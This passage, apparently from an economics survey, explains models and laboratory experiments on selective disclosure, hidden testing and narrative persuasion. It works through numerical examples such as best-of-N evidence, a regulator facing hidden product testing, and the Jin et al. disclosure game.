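After silence, a fully cursed receiver and a level-1 receiver who imagines random silence make the same guess, and Jin and colleagues treat them as a single naive benchmark. But the cursed receiver knows how often senders are silent overall, while the level-1 receiver may not. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask receivers how often they think senders are silent.

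Cheap talk separates the cursed and level-k models more clearly. A cursed receiver should rely on messages too little, but Cai and Wang found that receivers relied on them more than in equilibrium. Some of that reliance was justified, because senders were also more truthful than in equilibrium. A level-k model that starts from honest behavior explains both facts. According to Lafky and colleagues, each step of reasoning removes some of the initial honesty but not all of it.

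Varying the number of possible states is a weaker test of whether receivers reason only a few steps than it first appears. If a sender can only prove the exact number or stay silent, the receiver must go through four different guesses to reach full unraveling with five possible numbers, and eight with a hundred. But a receiver who stops at the second guess is about a quarter of the way up the range in both cases. Cursedness also makes concealment easier when there are more states. With two numbers, a sender with the higher one discloses at any χ, while with five, a sender with a 2 is sure to disclose only if χ is below one third.

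The evidence is mixed on whether behavior is closer to equilibrium when there are fewer states. Hsieh and Wang found that it was. In Li and Schipper's first 15 rounds, the two-quality game had a five-point advantage, but this was not statistically significant, and chance alone would give a gap of seven points. Li and Schipper suggest that people may think less hard about simpler games, in which case depth of reasoning is not a fixed limit.

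Learning also did not carry over from simpler games to more complex ones. Participants who had played 15 rounds with two qualities unraveled 68.9% of the time when they moved to four, barely more than complete beginners (67.8%). Anyone who had understood the argument should have been able to extend it. Li and Schipper also cite Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), who found that a person's level was fairly stable within one family of games but did not carry over to another, so estimates of it have much the same weakness as estimates of χ.

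Having subjects switch roles does not show which model is right either. Jin and colleagues found that subjects were shrewd as senders but naive as receivers, even when they played both roles. This matches the level-1 row of the table above. It also fits cursedness, because the receiver has no private information for the sender to overlook. Neither model explains why someone who has just withheld a 2 would not suspect others of doing the same.

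Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) studied a game in which workers could pay to reveal their productivity. According to Li and Schipper's summary, about 30% of players were naive, a quarter fit level 4 or higher, and levels 2 and 3 were the most common. These players seem to have reasoned at a range of levels, but they were all senders. Most receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues were close to either fully naive or not naive at all, which suggests that few reasoned at the levels in between.

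## Models of showing the best of many results

The furnace salesman who picks one chart from a dozen has more evidence than he has room to show. Milgrom's 1981 model covers this case, with a sender who holds N pieces of evidence and can show only K of them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to quantify.

The sender knows the true state and sees N independent signals about it. Better signals are relatively more common in better states. The sender can show up to K of these signals but cannot alter them. The receiver knows N and K, sees only what the sender shows, and tries to estimate the state accurately. The sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible.

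In one equilibrium, the sender shows the K best signals. The receiver's estimate rises with the quality of the evidence, so the sender always benefits from replacing a weaker signal with a stronger one, whatever the state. If the sender leaves a space empty, the receiver assumes the worst. The model has other equilibria, but this is the only one in which better evidence always leads to a better response.

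In these models, a sender has N signals and can show at most K of them. When K equals N, the sender can mislead only by hiding signals it could have shown. When K is smaller than N, unraveling can't be complete, because even an honest sender can't show everything. The receiver can infer that the missing signals are no better than the worst one shown, but not how bad they are.

### A worked example

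Farina and colleagues use four signals, the letters A to D. The good and bad states are equally likely at the start. The last column gives the face-value reading of each letter, which assumes the sender had no others.

| Letter | Probability in good state | Probability in bad state | Face-value belief that the state is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 0.82 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.56 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.44 |
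| D | 10% | 45% | 0.18 |

Suppose the sender can show one letter. A sender in the good state has at least one A with probability 1 − 0.55^N, and a sender in the bad state with probability 1 − 0.9^N. After seeing an A, the correct belief that the state is good is therefore

(1 − 0.55^N) / [(1 − 0.55^N) + (1 − 0.9^N)].

Even in the bad state, a sender has an A to show 65% of the time when N = 10 and more than 99% of the time when N = 50. The next table assumes that the sender always shows the best letter. It gives each receiver's expected squared error as a share of the prior variance, so a receiver who saw no evidence would score 100%.

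| Pool size N | Correct belief after an A | Face-value belief after an A | Error of rational receiver | Error of naive receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 77% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 79% | 115% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | over 99% | 140% |

Once the pool reaches six, the naive receiver would do better to ignore the evidence. Concealment was less harmful in the earlier example, where qualities were between 0 and 1 and even a fully cursed receiver avoided half of the error.

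Showing more letters can make the naive receiver more confident without making the evidence much better. A receiver who takes three As at face value reaches a belief of 0.99. The correct belief is 0.93 if the sender picked them from ten letters, but only 0.53 if the sender picked them from fifty.

### Why a larger pool can help a rational receiver

The rational receiver's error falls from 77% to 65% before it rises. Farina and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. In the imitation effect, a larger pool makes a sender in the bad state more likely to find a good signal, so a good signal is weaker evidence of the good state. In the revelation effect, a sender who shows a poor signal despite the larger pool must have found nothing better, so a poor signal is stronger evidence of the bad state.

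The letter B illustrates the revelation effect. The correct belief after seeing a B is a mildly encouraging 0.56 if the sender has only one letter, but it falls to 0.17 if the sender has four and to less than 0.01 if the sender has ten. The naive receiver believes 0.56 regardless, so a B from a sender with ten letters misleads this receiver even more than an A does. When senders have 50 letters, nearly all of them show an A, and the rational receiver learns almost nothing.

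Farina and colleagues use the correlation between the state and a rational receiver's estimate to measure how much the receiver learns. With room for three letters, they calculate a correlation of 0.70 for a pool of N = 3, 0.85 for N = 10 and 0.24 for N = 50. They credit Fishman and Hagerty (1990) with first showing that a larger pool can raise or lower what the receiver learns, in the case of one disclosed signal with two possible values. Increasing K, the number of signals shown, while holding N fixed always helps a rational receiver, because someone who sees the best three signals also sees the best one.

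Whether a larger pool helps also depends on the decision the receiver has to make. Suppose the receiver approves a product only if they think the probability of the good state is at least 0.75. An A is enough when N = 1, but when N = 10 even an A brings that probability only to 0.60, so the receiver rejects every product and both sides lose.

A lenient receiver, with an approval threshold of 0.30, gains from the same change. With N = 1, this receiver rejects only Ds, turning away 10% of good products and approving 55% of bad ones. With N = 10, the receiver rejects anything below an A, turning away only about 0.3% of good products and approving 65% of bad ones. At this threshold, a wrongful rejection does more than twice as much harm as a wrongful approval, so the drop in wrongful rejections outweighs the rise in wrongful approvals.

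### Measurements with no top grade

In the letter example, a large enough pool gives senders in both states the same top grade, but many measurements have no maximum value. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares a randomly chosen result with the highest of k results, where k is the pool size and the sender shows one result. Each result is x = θ + ε, where θ is the true effect and ε is random error.

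The answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, taking the best of k shifts the distribution up by log k. A rational receiver subtracts log k and is exactly as well informed as without the selection.

When errors are normally distributed, a rational receiver learns more from the best of several results than from one chosen at random. The best of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, but its standard deviation is only 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random error. A receiver who subtracts 1.54 therefore gets a more precise measurement, while a naive receiver, who subtracts nothing, overestimates the effect by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. As the number of results grows without limit, a rational receiver who sees only the best one approaches certainty about which of two possible effects is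 the true one, though extremely slowly.

Exponential errors have a thicker upper tail. The standard deviation of the best of ten is 1.24 times that of a single error, so selection instead hurts even a receiver who corrects for it. In general, if F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, more selection helps every rational receiver when −log(−log F) is convex and hurts every one when it is concave. If it is convex in some parts and concave in others, the effect depends on which mistakes the receiver most wants to avoid.

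The effect of selection also depends on what the sender selects. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) compare three ways to manipulate a trial, using a simplified model where everything takes one of two values. A researcher can recruit subjects on whom the treatment works especially well (selective recruitment), give the treatment to subjects who would have done well anyway (selective assignment), or run several experiments and report the most favorable one (selective reporting). A rational evaluator who needs strong evidence to accept a treatment loses from selective recruitment and selective reporting, but gains from selective assignment because the researcher's private knowledge of the subjects removes some of the noise from the comparison. A lenient evaluator gains from selective recruitment, because a treatment that fails even on favorable subjects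 is probably a bad one.

### Choosing how many tests to run

So far the number of tests, N, has been fixed. In hidden testing, the sender chooses N and the receiver does not see it.

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each independent test of it has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that 14 tests produce at least one positive is

1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51.

Someone who runs 14 tests and reports only the best can therefore get a positive result for a useless treatment about half the time. Suppose that one treatment in ten works and that a test detects a working treatment 80% of the time. The chance that a treatment with a positive result works is then 64% if only one test was run, but 18% if the result is the best of 14.

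If tests are costly, a receiver can protect against this by asking for many good results. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who privately runs one test after another and chooses which results to disclose. As a simple illustration, suppose that in the four-letter example the sender knows the state, each draw costs 1, and persuading the receiver is worth 50. An A takes about 2.2 draws on average in the good state and 10 in the bad state. If the receiver insists on six As, they cost about 13 in the good state and 60 in the bad state, so the sender tries to collect them only in the good state.

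This works only if the sender can show six letters. If the receiver will look at just one, a sender in the bad state will produce an A, because it costs only 10 and the prize is 50. Every sender then produces an A, and the receiver learns nothing.

Being able to test in secret can also hurt the sender. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) finds that a biased sender whose research effort is hidden has to do more research than one whose effort is visible, and that in equilibrium the sender discloses all of it. Much as in unraveling, receivers who expect twenty results and see fifteen will suspect that the other five were bad, so the sender has to produce all twenty. This leaves the sender strictly worse off, but the additional research can benefit society, so a law that compels disclosure can do harm. Henry also identifies cases where the sender does withhold evidence, which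 strengthens the argument for such a law.

In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues find a similar "rat race". With Gumbel errors, a receiver who correctly expects to see the best of k results subtracts log k from the reported one, so the researcher gains nothing from the additional tests. But a researcher who secretly ran fewer tests would face the same discount with a weaker result. The researcher would be better off with a way to prove how many tests were run.

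### When hidden testing harms a rational receiver

If the number of tests stayed the same, seeing every result could only help a rational receiver. But a sender who must publish everything may test less. Herresthal (2022) weighs these effects in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, which models a regulator and a company whose product may be unsafe. Both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the regulator demands a higher probability of safety. Tests cost nothing, and the company can keep testing until a deadline.

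In a simplified version with one test, 80 of 100 products are safe and 20 are unsafe, but nobody knows which. The test proves that 64 of the safe products are safe and 10 of the unsafe ones are unsafe. It is inconclusive for the other 26, of which 16 (62%) are safe. The regulator keeps a product if it is at least 70% likely to be safe.

Suppose the company is content with 30%. If the results are public, the company doesn't test, because testing would make it lose the 26 inconclusive products, which it would rather keep. All 100 products, including the 20 unsafe ones, stay on the market. If testing is hidden, the company tests, reports the 10 products proven unsafe and says nothing about the rest. The regulator is satisfied because 89% of the remaining 90 products are safe. Hidden testing therefore removes 10 unsafe products without making anyone worse off.

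Now suppose the company's own standard is 50%. It would test even in public, because catching all 20 unsafe products is worth more to it than keeping the 16 safe ones with inconclusive results. The regulator would then withdraw all 26 products with inconclusive results, as it prefers. Hidden testing lets the company keep them, which leaves the regulator worse off.

Herresthal's general result is similar. If the regulator is initially inclined enough to keep the product, hidden testing hurts the regulator when the two sides' standards are close and helps both sides when they are far apart. Silence is also good news in this model. It raises the probability that the product is safe from 80% to 89%, because the regulator knows that the company would have reported a product that failed even the company's own standard.

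The result depends on the company caring at least a little about safety. If it wanted to keep every product regardless, it would have no reason to report the 10 it had proven unsafe. The result also depends on inconclusive tests being mildly bad news. Herresthal notes that if they were mildly good news, the company would always test and the regulator could never gain from secrecy.

### When the receiver suspects additional tests

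*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to a first experiment, can then run a limited number of private ones, and discloses whichever private results are useful. A receiver who takes the disclosed results at face value holds what the paper calls the naive belief, which would be correct if the sender had disclosed every experiment they ran.

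In their example, the receiver takes action 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender's payoff is the number of the action. If the probability starts at 0.2, the best public test raises it to 1/3 six times in ten and lowers it to zero otherwise. Without further tests, the sender's average payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Once the probability is 1/3, however, the sender is tempted to run a private test that reveals the state and publish the result only if it is good. A naive receiver would move to action 3 after good news and stay at 2 after silence, raising the sender's average payoff to 1.4. A rational receiver who suspects this takes silence as bad news. Since 1/3 is the lowest probability that supports action 2, even a slight suspicion makes the receiver drop to action 0 after silence.

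The sender can dispel the suspicion if the receiver knows how many private tests are possible. If the limit is three, the sender can run three worthless tests and publish them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. This fails when the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about the limit, and in cases like this example the sender then earns less than 1.2 in every equilibrium. If one limit is nearly certain, the sender can still earn close to 1.2. The mere possibility of hidden tests can therefore reduce the sender's credibility with a rational receiver.

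### Receivers who are naive or do not know N

Additional tests directly benefit a sender who faces a naive receiver. In the letter example with K = 1, a naive receiver's average belief is 0.50 when the sender has one letter, 0.77 with ten and almost 0.82 with fifty. A rational receiver's average belief is 0.50 in every case, so all of the increase is error. The first nine additional letters add far more error than the next forty.

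Farina and colleagues extend their model to a population in which some receivers are rational and others take both silence and selected evidence at face value. Ispano, in *Selective disclosure*, calls a similar error an "all you see is what there is" bias. The share of naive receivers affects how much a sender hides in models of concealment, but it hardly matters to a sender who selects from a large pool, because both kinds of receiver respond better to better letters. A sender with one letter would rather stay silent than show a naive receiver a C or a D, and half of one-letter senders have a C or a D. When senders have ten letters, only 1.4% have nothing better than a C, so almost none stay silent.

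A naive receiver can do as well with selected evidence as with a random sample. *Strategic Sample Selection*, by Di Tillio and colleagues, shows that if errors are symmetric and false positives and false negatives are equally harmful at the starting belief, a naive receiver does equally well with one random result and with the better of two. The additional false positives exactly offset the false negatives avoided. The letter example is also symmetric, and the naive receiver's error there is 77% for both N = 1 and N = 2. It then rises with every further letter.

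Not knowing N is a separate problem that affects even rational receivers. Suppose half of all senders have one letter and half have fifty, and the receiver cannot tell which. After an A, the correct belief is 0.57, which is too low for a sender who had only that letter and too high for one who had fifty, but right on average. After a B, the correct belief is now 0.55, so a sender whose only letter is an A is rated barely higher than one who shows a B. The Gumbel case is no longer neutral either, because the receiver does not know how much to subtract.

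A receiver may also understand selection perfectly and still guess N wrongly. Someone who assumes that an A was the best of three letters will believe 0.75. If the sender had fifty letters, the correct belief is 0.50. Farina and colleagues tell receivers the value of N in their experiment so that a wrong guess about N is not mistaken for selection neglect.

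## Persuasion by supplying an interpretation of known facts

A sender can also mislead receivers who already have all the facts by telling them what those facts mean. For about forty years, the car rental company Avis advertised with the slogan "We are number two. We try harder." Many customers already knew that Avis was smaller than its rival Hertz. The advertisements contained little other information, but they offered a flattering explanation of that fact. Because receivers can check a fact more easily than an explanation, a sender who is not allowed to misstate facts can still explain them falsely.

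### Meaning borrowed from another situation

Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, assume that people group similar situations into categories and interpret a message the same way across a category. One example is a shampoo sold with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". The shampoo contained some silk, but a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. People like silky hair, and buyers who group hair and shampoo together come to like silk in shampoo too. Mullainathan and his colleagues call this transference.

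In the model, a buyer's estimate after a message is a weighted average of what the message implies in the current situation and what it would imply in the other situation in the category. Suppose the current situation is shampoo and the other is hair, which has a weight of 30%, and that learning hair is silky justifies a quality estimate 10 points higher than learning it is not. Silk in shampoo justifies no increase, but the buyer's estimate still rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The manufacturer will add silk if doing so costs less than those 3 points are worth, but would not add it if buyers were rational.

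The same averaging can make silence less damaging to a persuader. Mullainathan and colleagues note in the abstract of a 2006 version of their paper that a persuader can drop informative messages without the audience assuming the worst. Suppose a diner interprets a missing hygiene grade by giving equal weight to restaurants in this city, which issues grades, and restaurants in a neighboring city, which does not. A missing grade in the neighboring city means nothing, so if quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the diner values silence exactly as the half-cursed receiver described earlier does, and restaurants below 1/3 stay silent. The degree of cursedness here comes from how people group situations, much as it does with analogy classes.

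The Avis slogan changes the category in which people place the company. Mullainathan and colleagues call this framing. A company that is second in sales could be a loser or an underdog. In their model, people choose the category that is more likely given what they have seen and ignore the other. A slogan about trying harder makes people think of underdogs, so they count Avis's lower sales in its favor.

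An experiment by Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto (1994) supports the idea that irrelevant facts can persuade. Participants preferred down jackets with "alpine class" fill even when the experimenters told them it was irrelevant. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that the participants interpreted "alpine" as they would in a situation where the word is informative, such as buying skis. But the experiment does not show which situation they had in mind, and a researcher who can choose the situation after seeing the results could explain almost any response.

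### Accounts that fit better than the truth

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a receiver who can judge explanations but does not come up with new ones. Sender and receiver both see the same history, such as a fund's past returns. The receiver wants to know the state, such as whether the fund is good, and starts with a prior belief about it. A model specifies how probable the history was in each possible state. The receiver has a default model, and the sender proposes another. The receiver adopts the proposal if it makes the history at least as probable overall as the default does. The receiver then updates the prior by Bayes' rule as if the adopted model were true.

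This rule limits what the sender can achieve. After the receiver adopts model m, the belief in a state is

belief = prior × P(history | state, m) / P(history | m).

The probability P(history | state, m) cannot exceed 1, and the receiver adopts m only if P(history | m) is at least P(history | default). Therefore

belief ≤ prior / P(history | default).

If the prior is 0.2 and the history has a probability of 0.25 under the default, the receiver's belief in the state can reach at most 0.8. To reach this limit, the sender claims that the history was certain to happen if the state is true and had a probability of 1/16 otherwise. The overall probability is then 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25, the same as under the default, and the sender is assumed to win ties. If the history has a probability of 0.2 or less under the default, a receiver who is open to any model can become certain of the state.

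Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a broker who wants a client to invest in a fund that had high returns last year. The client thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. Given these beliefs, the probability of high returns was 35%, and seeing them raises the client's estimate of the probability that the fund is good from 20% to 43%. The client will invest only if that estimate is at least 50%.

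If the broker claims that high returns prove a fund is good, the client does not believe it, because the claim would give high returns only a 20% chance, compared with 35% under the client's default interpretation. The broker does better to say that good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them about 19% of the time. This explanation also gives high returns a 35% chance, and it raises the client's belief that the fund is good to 57%. If the client had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the broker could have raised that belief to at most 33%, and no explanation of last year's returns would have persuaded the client to invest.

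### Why random data leave the most room

Another of their examples is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, the chance of success is the same for every startup, and before seeing the record, the investor considers every value of that chance equally likely. The correct forecast for the next startup is therefore a 4/7, or 57%, chance of success. The entrepreneur says things changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. An investor who accepts this forecasts 4/5, or 80%. The record is more probable under the entrepreneur's model (8.3%) than under the true one (1.7%), so the investor adopts the entrepreneur's model and overestimates the chance of success by 23 percentage points.

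The entrepreneur can mislead an investor who is open to any model even more. The record had a probability of 1/60 under the true model, so the investor's belief in any success rate can rise to 60 times its prior. The entrepreneur can therefore move all of the investor's belief to the top sixtieth of the range, where the average success rate is above 99%. The next table gives the same calculation for two other records.

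| Record | Probability under the true model | Correct forecast | Highest forecast the sender can induce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 1/2 | 67% | 75% |
| Five successes | 1/6 | 86% | 92% |
| Two failures, then three successes | 1/60 | 57% | 99% |

The last two records are equally long, but the sender can much more easily find an account that fits the mixed one better than the true model does. A true model of a random process spreads its probability over many possible records, so it gives each mixed record a low probability. The sender sees the record first and can design an account for that record alone.

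More data can help the sender when the data are open to interpretation. A long political career, for example, gives both a candidate and the candidate's opponents plenty of material to interpret. Data that everyone interprets the same way make persuasion harder. Proof that someone is 29 establishes that they are too young to be president of the United States, whatever story anyone tells.

The investor's mistake resembles selection neglect, except that the entrepreneur has selected the explanation rather than the facts. The investor treats the two accounts as equally plausible beforehand and ignores that the entrepreneur could have placed the change at any point that suited him. An investor who knew that such changes happen in one career in twenty, and are equally likely after any of the first four startups, would average over all the possibilities and forecast 59%, close to the correct 57%.

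Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who demand a better fit from senders with a conflict of interest, and receivers who average the models they hear. Their main results remain qualitatively the same.

### Stories told before the data arrive

The entrepreneur's account works because he already knows the record. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a sender who must offer one or more models without knowing what data the receiver will see. After seeing the data, the receiver adopts whichever model fits them best.

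Suppose the broker speaks before last year's returns come out, and the client's default model is correct. A model's probabilities for high and low returns must add up to 100%, so a model that explains high returns better than the default does must explain low returns worse. The broker can get around this by offering two contradictory models. In one, good funds always have high returns, and bad funds have them 20% of the time. In the other, good funds always have low returns at first because they invest patiently, and bad funds have low returns 57.5% of the time.

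| Last year's returns | Fit of the default | Fit of the better story | Correct belief that the fund is good | Belief after adopting the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| Low | 65% | 66% | 8% | 30% |

The client becomes too optimistic whatever the returns. On average, the client believes the fund has a 39% chance of being good, although only 20% of funds are. With the first story alone, the client would return to the default after low returns, and the average would be about 25%. A client who noticed that the broker had a flattering story ready for every outcome would have good reason to distrust both stories.

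### Why rival accounts need not restore accuracy

In the model of Schwartzstein and Sunderam, competition between senders favors accounts that make the past look inevitable, even when those accounts are false. Suppose a rival tells the investor that the entrepreneur's record would have been the same whatever the chance of success. Under this account, the record had a probability of 1, so no other account can fit better. But the record is then no evidence about the chance of success, so the investor returns to the prior forecast of 50%. The same kind of account would return the broker's client to 20%, although the correct belief is 43%.

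With two or more senders and a receiver who is open to any model, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver keeps the prior belief. The correct belief can also be an equilibrium, but adding more senders may eliminate it. Even an honest adviser may do better with a false account that fits the past closely and happens to lead to the right conclusion, because rivals will find that account harder to beat. In later work on social networks, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that exchanging interpretations often leaves people closer to their prior beliefs than they were before.

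These results cover rivals who interpret the same facts, but not rivals who can bring new evidence. Senders also have an advantage when the receiver already finds their conclusion likely. The broker cannot make the client more than 57% confident that the fund is good, but a rival could make the client certain that it is bad, for instance by arguing that only reckless funds have high returns.

### When several explanations fit equally well

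Sometimes two interpretations fit the known facts equally well, so fit cannot show which one is right. *Causal Narratives* discusses parents who are considering a ban on social media because heavy use goes together with depression. Suppose that 50 of 100 teenagers are depressed, and that 40 of the depressed teenagers and 20 of the others are heavy users. Of the 40 light users, 10 (25%) are depressed. If heavy use causes depression, a ban that turned everyone into light users should cut the number of depressed teenagers from 50 to 25. If depression causes heavy use, the ban would not help.

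In the model of competing narratives by Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), a narrative is a causal account of this kind, and people favor "hopeful" narratives, which lead to optimistic beliefs. In the example, they would favor the account in which the ban works. The most hopeful narrative should therefore prevail, even if another is more accurate.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) compares two other ways of judging a causal account. Naive receivers accept any account consistent with the data on the variables the sender mentions. Sophisticated receivers accept an account only if the data rule out every alternative. Only a naive parent would therefore accept the case for the ban. Because naive parents rely on the sender's choice of variables, the sender can also mislead them by leaving one out.

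### Experiments on narrative persuasion

In *Narrative Persuasion* (2024), Barron and Fries tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's idea with financial advice. In the main treatments, 360 online participants acted as investors and 360 as advisers. Each investor-adviser pair saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its CEO once during those years, and that the chance of success was constant under each CEO. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current CEO. The adviser sent a message stating the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it, and was free to lie.

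Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, others if it was low, and the rest if it was accurate. Investors knew that the three kinds were equally common but didn't know which kind they had. An adviser who wanted a high estimate could, for example, claim that the CEO had changed in year 3 instead of year 6, so that more of the good years seemed to fall under the current CEO.

Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisers wanted, even when everyone knew that the adviser had no more information than the investor. A fully rational investor would have learned nothing from the message in that situation. Advisers also made their stories fit the company's overall results. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current CEO's chance of success and understated the previous CEO's.

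To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries added a computerized adviser and asked investors to choose between its message and the human's. In four of the five rounds, the computer always stated the current chance of success correctly, but its account of the earlier years either fitted the record closely or was random. A close fit made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message. Going from the worst possible fit to the best reduced that likelihood by about 14 points.

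Fit therefore matters, but much less than in the theory, where the better-fitting account always wins. The experiment probably understates the effect of fit somewhat, because the human advisers saw the computer's message first and improved the fit of their own messages when the computer's fit was good.

In the remaining round, the computer described the true process completely, and investors still chose the human's account 49% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. This shows that investors could not recognize the truth when they saw it next to an account that someone had written to fit the record. It does not mean that half of them were deceived, since a third of the human advisers were paid to be helpful.

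In separate treatments, Barron and Fries tested three ways of protecting investors, including telling them what their adviser stood to gain and having them form their own estimate first. None of the three brought the average investor closer to the truth. Barron and Fries registered further treatments on how people update their beliefs in *Narrative Persuasion 3* (2025). Researchers at UC San Diego are running an *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026).

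*Fooling Yourself* (2026) tests whether people can ignore irrelevant facts within a story. Participants followed a theft investigation in which some clues pointed to a suspect and others were irrelevant. After an irrelevant clue, they lost some of the confidence they had gained from earlier clues. The effect was weaker in an equivalent abstract task. It disappeared when participants saw a message saying there was no new clue instead of an irrelevant one.

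A sender facing damaging evidence might therefore gain more by adding irrelevant details than by saying nothing. But unlike the silk in the shampoo, such details would also weaken evidence in the sender's favor.

### Other reasons an account persuades

*Causal Persuasion* cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants were remarkably good at rejecting causal explanations that contradicted the data. But several explanations can fit the same data, and people may choose one of them because it is simpler, more hopeful or more familiar.

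An account may also change which facts people remember. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models a voter who has gathered signals over time and a politician who can either present new evidence or tell a story that brings some of the old signals to mind. After hearing the story, the voter judges from a selected sample of the signals, even though the politician has withheld nothing and every remembered fact is true. A rival account that fits the facts better might not help this voter much, because the voter would still check both accounts against an incomplete memory of the facts.

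## Laboratory games in which senders may stay silent

In a laboratory, experimenters can rule out innocent reasons for silence by giving every sender a number, making it free to report, and telling the receivers so. They also know the numbers that senders withhold, so they can measure over-guessing, which is how far receivers' guesses about silent senders exceed the true numbers.

### A game with five numbers

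Jin and colleagues recruited 324 people, most of them undergraduates, to play 45 rounds of such a game at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired the players anonymously and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender clicked "report" or "skip". The receiver saw either the true number or a blank space, and knew from the instructions that a blank meant the sender had skipped. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half.

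For a secret number b and a guess a, the receiver earned 110 − 20|b − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 20|5 − a|^1.4. So the receiver wanted an accurate guess, while the sender wanted a high one. Players saw the payoffs in a table, so they did not need the formulas. As in the 1-to-5 example, after silence the receiver would guess 1 under full unraveling and 3 if fully naive.

The game had three versions. In one, 114 players kept the same role throughout and received no feedback. In another, 120 players also received no feedback, but the computer reassigned roles each round. The other 90 players changed roles too, and after each round they learned the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

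| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s reported | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 2s reported | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| 3s reported | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| 4s reported | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| 5s reported | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average withheld number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
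| Over-guessing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

These figures are from the 2018 working paper. The online appendix to Jin and colleagues' 2021 article has the same figures for changing roles without feedback.

Without feedback, senders with a 2 had good reason to stay silent, because receivers then guessed above 2 on average. With feedback, the average guess was only 1.90, so over the whole session these senders would have done slightly better by reporting. Senders with a 3 did better by reporting in every version. Receivers were only partly naive. Without feedback, their average guess was about 40% of the way from the correct average to the naive guess of 3, which corresponds to a cursedness of χ = 0.4. Their mistake was slightly larger than the table shows, because the most profitable guess was a little below the correct average. With fixed roles, it would have been about 1.62.

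In rounds where the sender stayed silent, receivers with fixed roles earned 22% less than they would have under full unraveling, counting from the lowest possible payment. Roughly two fifths of this loss came from misjudging silence. The rest would have remained even if receivers had made the best possible guess, because they did not know the exact number.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the players might have settled into another equilibrium with more silence. By the unraveling argument, this is possible only if there is a number above 1 that senders never report, but players reported every number at least some of the time.

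### What each side believed

After the 45 rounds, the players stated what they thought the other side had done. Without feedback, senders estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27 with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, close to the true figures. In every version, more than 85% of senders' decisions fit their stated beliefs. Senders therefore seem to have withheld numbers deliberately and with a fairly accurate idea of what they would gain.

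Receivers were less accurate. In the versions without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. The mistake about 2s matters little by itself, because 2 is close to the average withheld number. With fixed roles, it would raise the estimate after silence only from 1.71 to 1.73. The mistake about 3s matters more, because each additional 3 among the silent senders raises the average.

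These answers are only rough evidence, because players gave them at the end and earned nothing for accuracy. But receivers whose stated beliefs implied a higher average for withheld numbers did guess higher during the game.

### Separating naivety from confusion and generosity

Some receivers guessed wrong even when they could see the number. With fixed roles, the average guess was 4.71 after a reported 5 and 1.25 after a reported 1. These players may have been confused, or may have guessed too high on purpose to give the sender more money. Either could also raise guesses after silence.

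Jin and colleagues therefore used the guesses about reported numbers to estimate how common both habits were. They left out 14 receivers who had guessed wrong more than three quarters of the time. Among the rest, they estimated that confusion explained 11.4% of guesses with fixed roles, 7.8% with changing roles, and 4.6% with both changing roles and feedback. They estimated that generosity affected at most 4% of guesses.

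They then added a measure of naivety that works like χ, which reduced the average gap between predicted and actual over-guessing from more than 1.2 points to between 0.09 and 0.24. This comparison overstates the improvement because the 2018 paper's predictions without naivety are the same as those for reported numbers, as if receivers knew what the sender had withheld. A receiver with correct beliefs would have guessed 1.5 after silence. Using that guess as the prediction without naivety, the gap is about half a point with fixed roles, so naivety still explains much of the over-guessing.

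The estimates of naivety themselves are very imprecise:

| Version | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 4.0% | 58.6% |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 2.9% | 56.2% |
| Changing roles, feedback | 0.1% | 14.0% |

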